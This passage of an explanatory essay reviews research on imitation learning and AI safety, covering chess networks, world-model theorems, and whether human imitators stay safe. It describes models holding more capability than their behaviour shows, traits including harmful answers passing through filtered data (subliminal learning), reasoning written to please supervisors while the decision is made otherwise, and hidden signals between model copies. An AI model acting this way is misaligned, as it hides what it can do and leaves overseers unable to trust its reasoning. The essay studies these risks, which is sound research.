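
Changing the network's stored information about the later move changed its choice, which is stronger evidence of looking ahead than behaviour alone. But this does not show that the network copied the method of its expert, a search program. The program examines positions one after another and keeps statistics on each, while the network computes its answer in a single pass. Training on the results of a search seems to have produced a different way of looking ahead.

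Resemblances to people also need careful checking. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (Litman, 2026) studied Maia-3, which can imitate players of any rating without changing its weights. Litman removed the contribution of each of 128 small components in turn and measured the effect on particular moves. As the imitated rating rose from 700 to 2500, the average position of the components that mattered for a fork (here, an attack on the king and queen together) moved 0.5 to 0.9 of a layer deeper into the eight-layer network.

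Litman notes that this resembles a finding that stronger human players plan further ahead, but this is only an analogy so far. If deeper layers corresponded to looking further ahead, the shift should be larger for a checkmate in three moves than for a checkmate in one, but the measurements showed no clear difference. Quiet moves and blunders also shifted to deeper layers.

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent that can achieve a wide range of many-step goals nearly as well as possible must contain an approximate model of how its actions affect the world. Anyone who can give the agent goals and watch its choices can recover that model.

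Suppose a robot's push moves a block with some unknown probability. We offer the robot a choice of two goals for the next 100 pushes: move the block at most *k* times, or move it more than *k* times. Its first action shows which goal it has chosen, and a competent robot chooses the one it is more likely to achieve. If we repeat the offer with larger values of *k* and its choice changes at about 70, the probability must be about 70 per cent. Goals with more steps give more precise estimates. The theorem assumes that the agent can observe the whole situation and get from any situation to any other. It does not apply to an agent that pursues only immediate goals.

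A clone that can only land an aircraft may therefore be too narrow for the theorem to apply. Even for a general agent, the recovered model describes the world instead of the expert. Two agents that act almost perfectly in the same world must give nearly the same model, even if one learned from a pilot and the other from trial and error. By Anderson's argument, the two could also store that model in different forms.

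### Whether an imitator of people would be safe

Much of the concern about advanced AI is that a system trained to achieve a result may find a harmful way to do so. Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter argue that an AI that imitates people is unlikely to pursue dangerous goals, because the people it imitates are unlikely to pursue them. If almost no one would try to seize control of the power grid when asked to run a laboratory, an accurate imitator would almost never try to either.

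An advantage of the argument is that it holds even if the imitator does not reason as the expert does. If an imitator behaves as a decent person would in every situation that matters, its inner workings cannot make its behaviour harmful. The theorem about imitators that ask the expert when uncertain gives the argument some mathematical support, but an ordinary neural network trained on a log has no such guarantee. The people in the log have also never had some of the powers an AI system might have, such as running thousands of copies of themselves, so the log gives little evidence of how they would use those powers.

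Eliezer Yudkowsky replies in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that predicting a person can take more ability than being that person. One example is a web page that gives a hash followed by the text it came from. A hash is a short code that a computer can easily calculate from a text but cannot feasibly turn back into it. The page's writer only had to run a program, but someone predicting the page word by word would have to reverse the hash. Similarly, scientists can copy their results from an instrument, but a perfect predictor of their paper would have to know how the experiment would turn out.

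The training objective therefore keeps rewarding abilities that no writer had. Yudkowsky adds that predicting people is a different task from being a person, so it would be surprising if a network predicted them by thinking as they do. Such a system might imitate people closely on everything in its training data and still have abilities, and perhaps aims, that they lack, and its behaviour in familiar situations would not reveal the difference.

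This argument applies to a perfect predictor, and a real network may learn far less than a perfect predictor would need. A network that can't reverse the hash spreads its probability over many possible texts and has a higher loss as a result. A network could also have greater ability without having a harmful goal. But real imitators can have more skill than they normally show. The chess networks, for example, played better when sampled at low temperature.

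Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Playing Dumb*. They studied over a million positions in which Maia-2 blunders when set to imitate a weak player but finds the best move when set to imitate a strong one. Simple classifiers could read 172 chess concepts, such as threats to particular pieces, from its internal state with about 96 per cent accuracy, whatever the skill setting. The researchers then retrained only the last layer, which turns the internal state into a move. This raised the share of best moves on new positions at the weakest setting from 14.4 to 82.8 per cent.

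Retraining the last layer on the best moves taught it something new, but it could not have picked those moves unless the internal state already contained the information needed to choose them. The result shows that a network can contain much more knowledge than the person it imitates has, and that testing only its behaviour can underestimate what it could do. Because Maia-2 had also trained on strong players, the result doesn't show that predicting weak players is enough to produce this knowledge.

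Yudkowsky's argument makes human-like behaviour weaker evidence of human-like reasoning, while Cohen and Hutter's argument requires only the behaviour. The two arguments conflict over situations that the training data do not cover. If the imitator asks a person whenever its candidate policies disagree, and one of those policies is right, a hidden difference in its reasoning is unlikely to do harm. An imitator that never asks has to extrapolate, and how it does so depends on inner workings that the data do not determine.

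#### Traits hidden in harmless data

Removing bad behaviour from a log does not always stop a model trained on the log from picking up that behaviour, as Cloud, Le and colleagues found in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). They instructed a language model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed anything that was not a plain sequence, then trained a second copy of the original model on the rest. When they asked this copy for its favourite animal, it chose the owl more than 60 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent before training. In another experiment, they trained a model on numbers written by one that had learned to give harmful answers. The new model sometimes gave harmful answers too, although they had also removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666.

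The effect largely disappeared when teacher and student were different kinds of model. A short calculation shows why shared starting weights matter. Suppose both models start from weights θ₀, and a little training moves the teacher to θ₀ + Δ. For any input, let the matrix J describe how small changes in the weights change the output. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about JΔ. If the student takes a small training step of size η to reduce the squared difference, its weights move by ηJᵀJΔ. The overlap between this movement and the teacher's is

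Δ·(ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖²,

which is never negative. Whatever the input is about, copying the teacher's output moves the student in the teacher's direction, or at least not away from it. If the two models started from different weights, J would be different for each, and the result would no longer follow. The calculation covers only small changes, so it makes the experiments less surprising without fully explaining them.

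A human expert shares no weights with a neural network, so this mechanism does not apply to logs of people. It matters when a language model writes training data, including reasoning traces, for a closely related student model. People may read every line of such a trace, find nothing wrong, and still train a student that acquires a trait they never saw. Similar behaviour on the training data would then be a poor guide to whether the student is safe elsewhere.

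### The case for supervising reasoning

Matching actions are weak evidence of matching goals, so it might be safer to judge how a system reaches its answers. Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun, then at the AI research organisation Ought, argue for this in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022). Training on results rewards any method that scores well, including one that exploits a mistake in the scoring. It also requires measurable results, which are hard to get when the task is to advise on a policy whose effects will take 20 years to appear. If people judge each step instead, they can reject a method they don't understand before anyone acts on the answer.

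Judging steps can also improve results. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI trained one model to judge whether each line of a mathematical solution was correct, and another to judge only whether the final answer was likely to be right. Each then picked the best of many attempts at every problem in a test set. The model that judged steps picked a correct answer 78 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for the other. But it judged only whether the lines were valid mathematics, not whether they showed how the network that wrote them had found the answer.

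Supervising the reasoning protects people only if the written steps control the action, and the tests with shuffled mazes and planted hints show that they may not. Supervisors also have to recognise bad steps, as well as bad plans whose steps each look harmless. And rewarding good explanations must not teach the system to write explanations that please the supervisors while it decides in some other way. Changing the written steps can reveal such a mismatch, but only in the cases tested.

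An engineer can also build the system so that it has to use its steps, as in procedure cloning. A system for office work could pass each written step to a fresh copy of a model that sees nothing else. A copy could then act on an earlier copy's unwritten plan only if the text carried a hidden signal. Nobody would have checked how the network produces each step, so the steps would still have to be small enough for a person to judge by their results. Some skills may not divide into steps. If a pilot can't say how she times the flare, a supervisor has no steps to approve, and the engineer would have to go back to testing what the aircraft does during that part of the landing.
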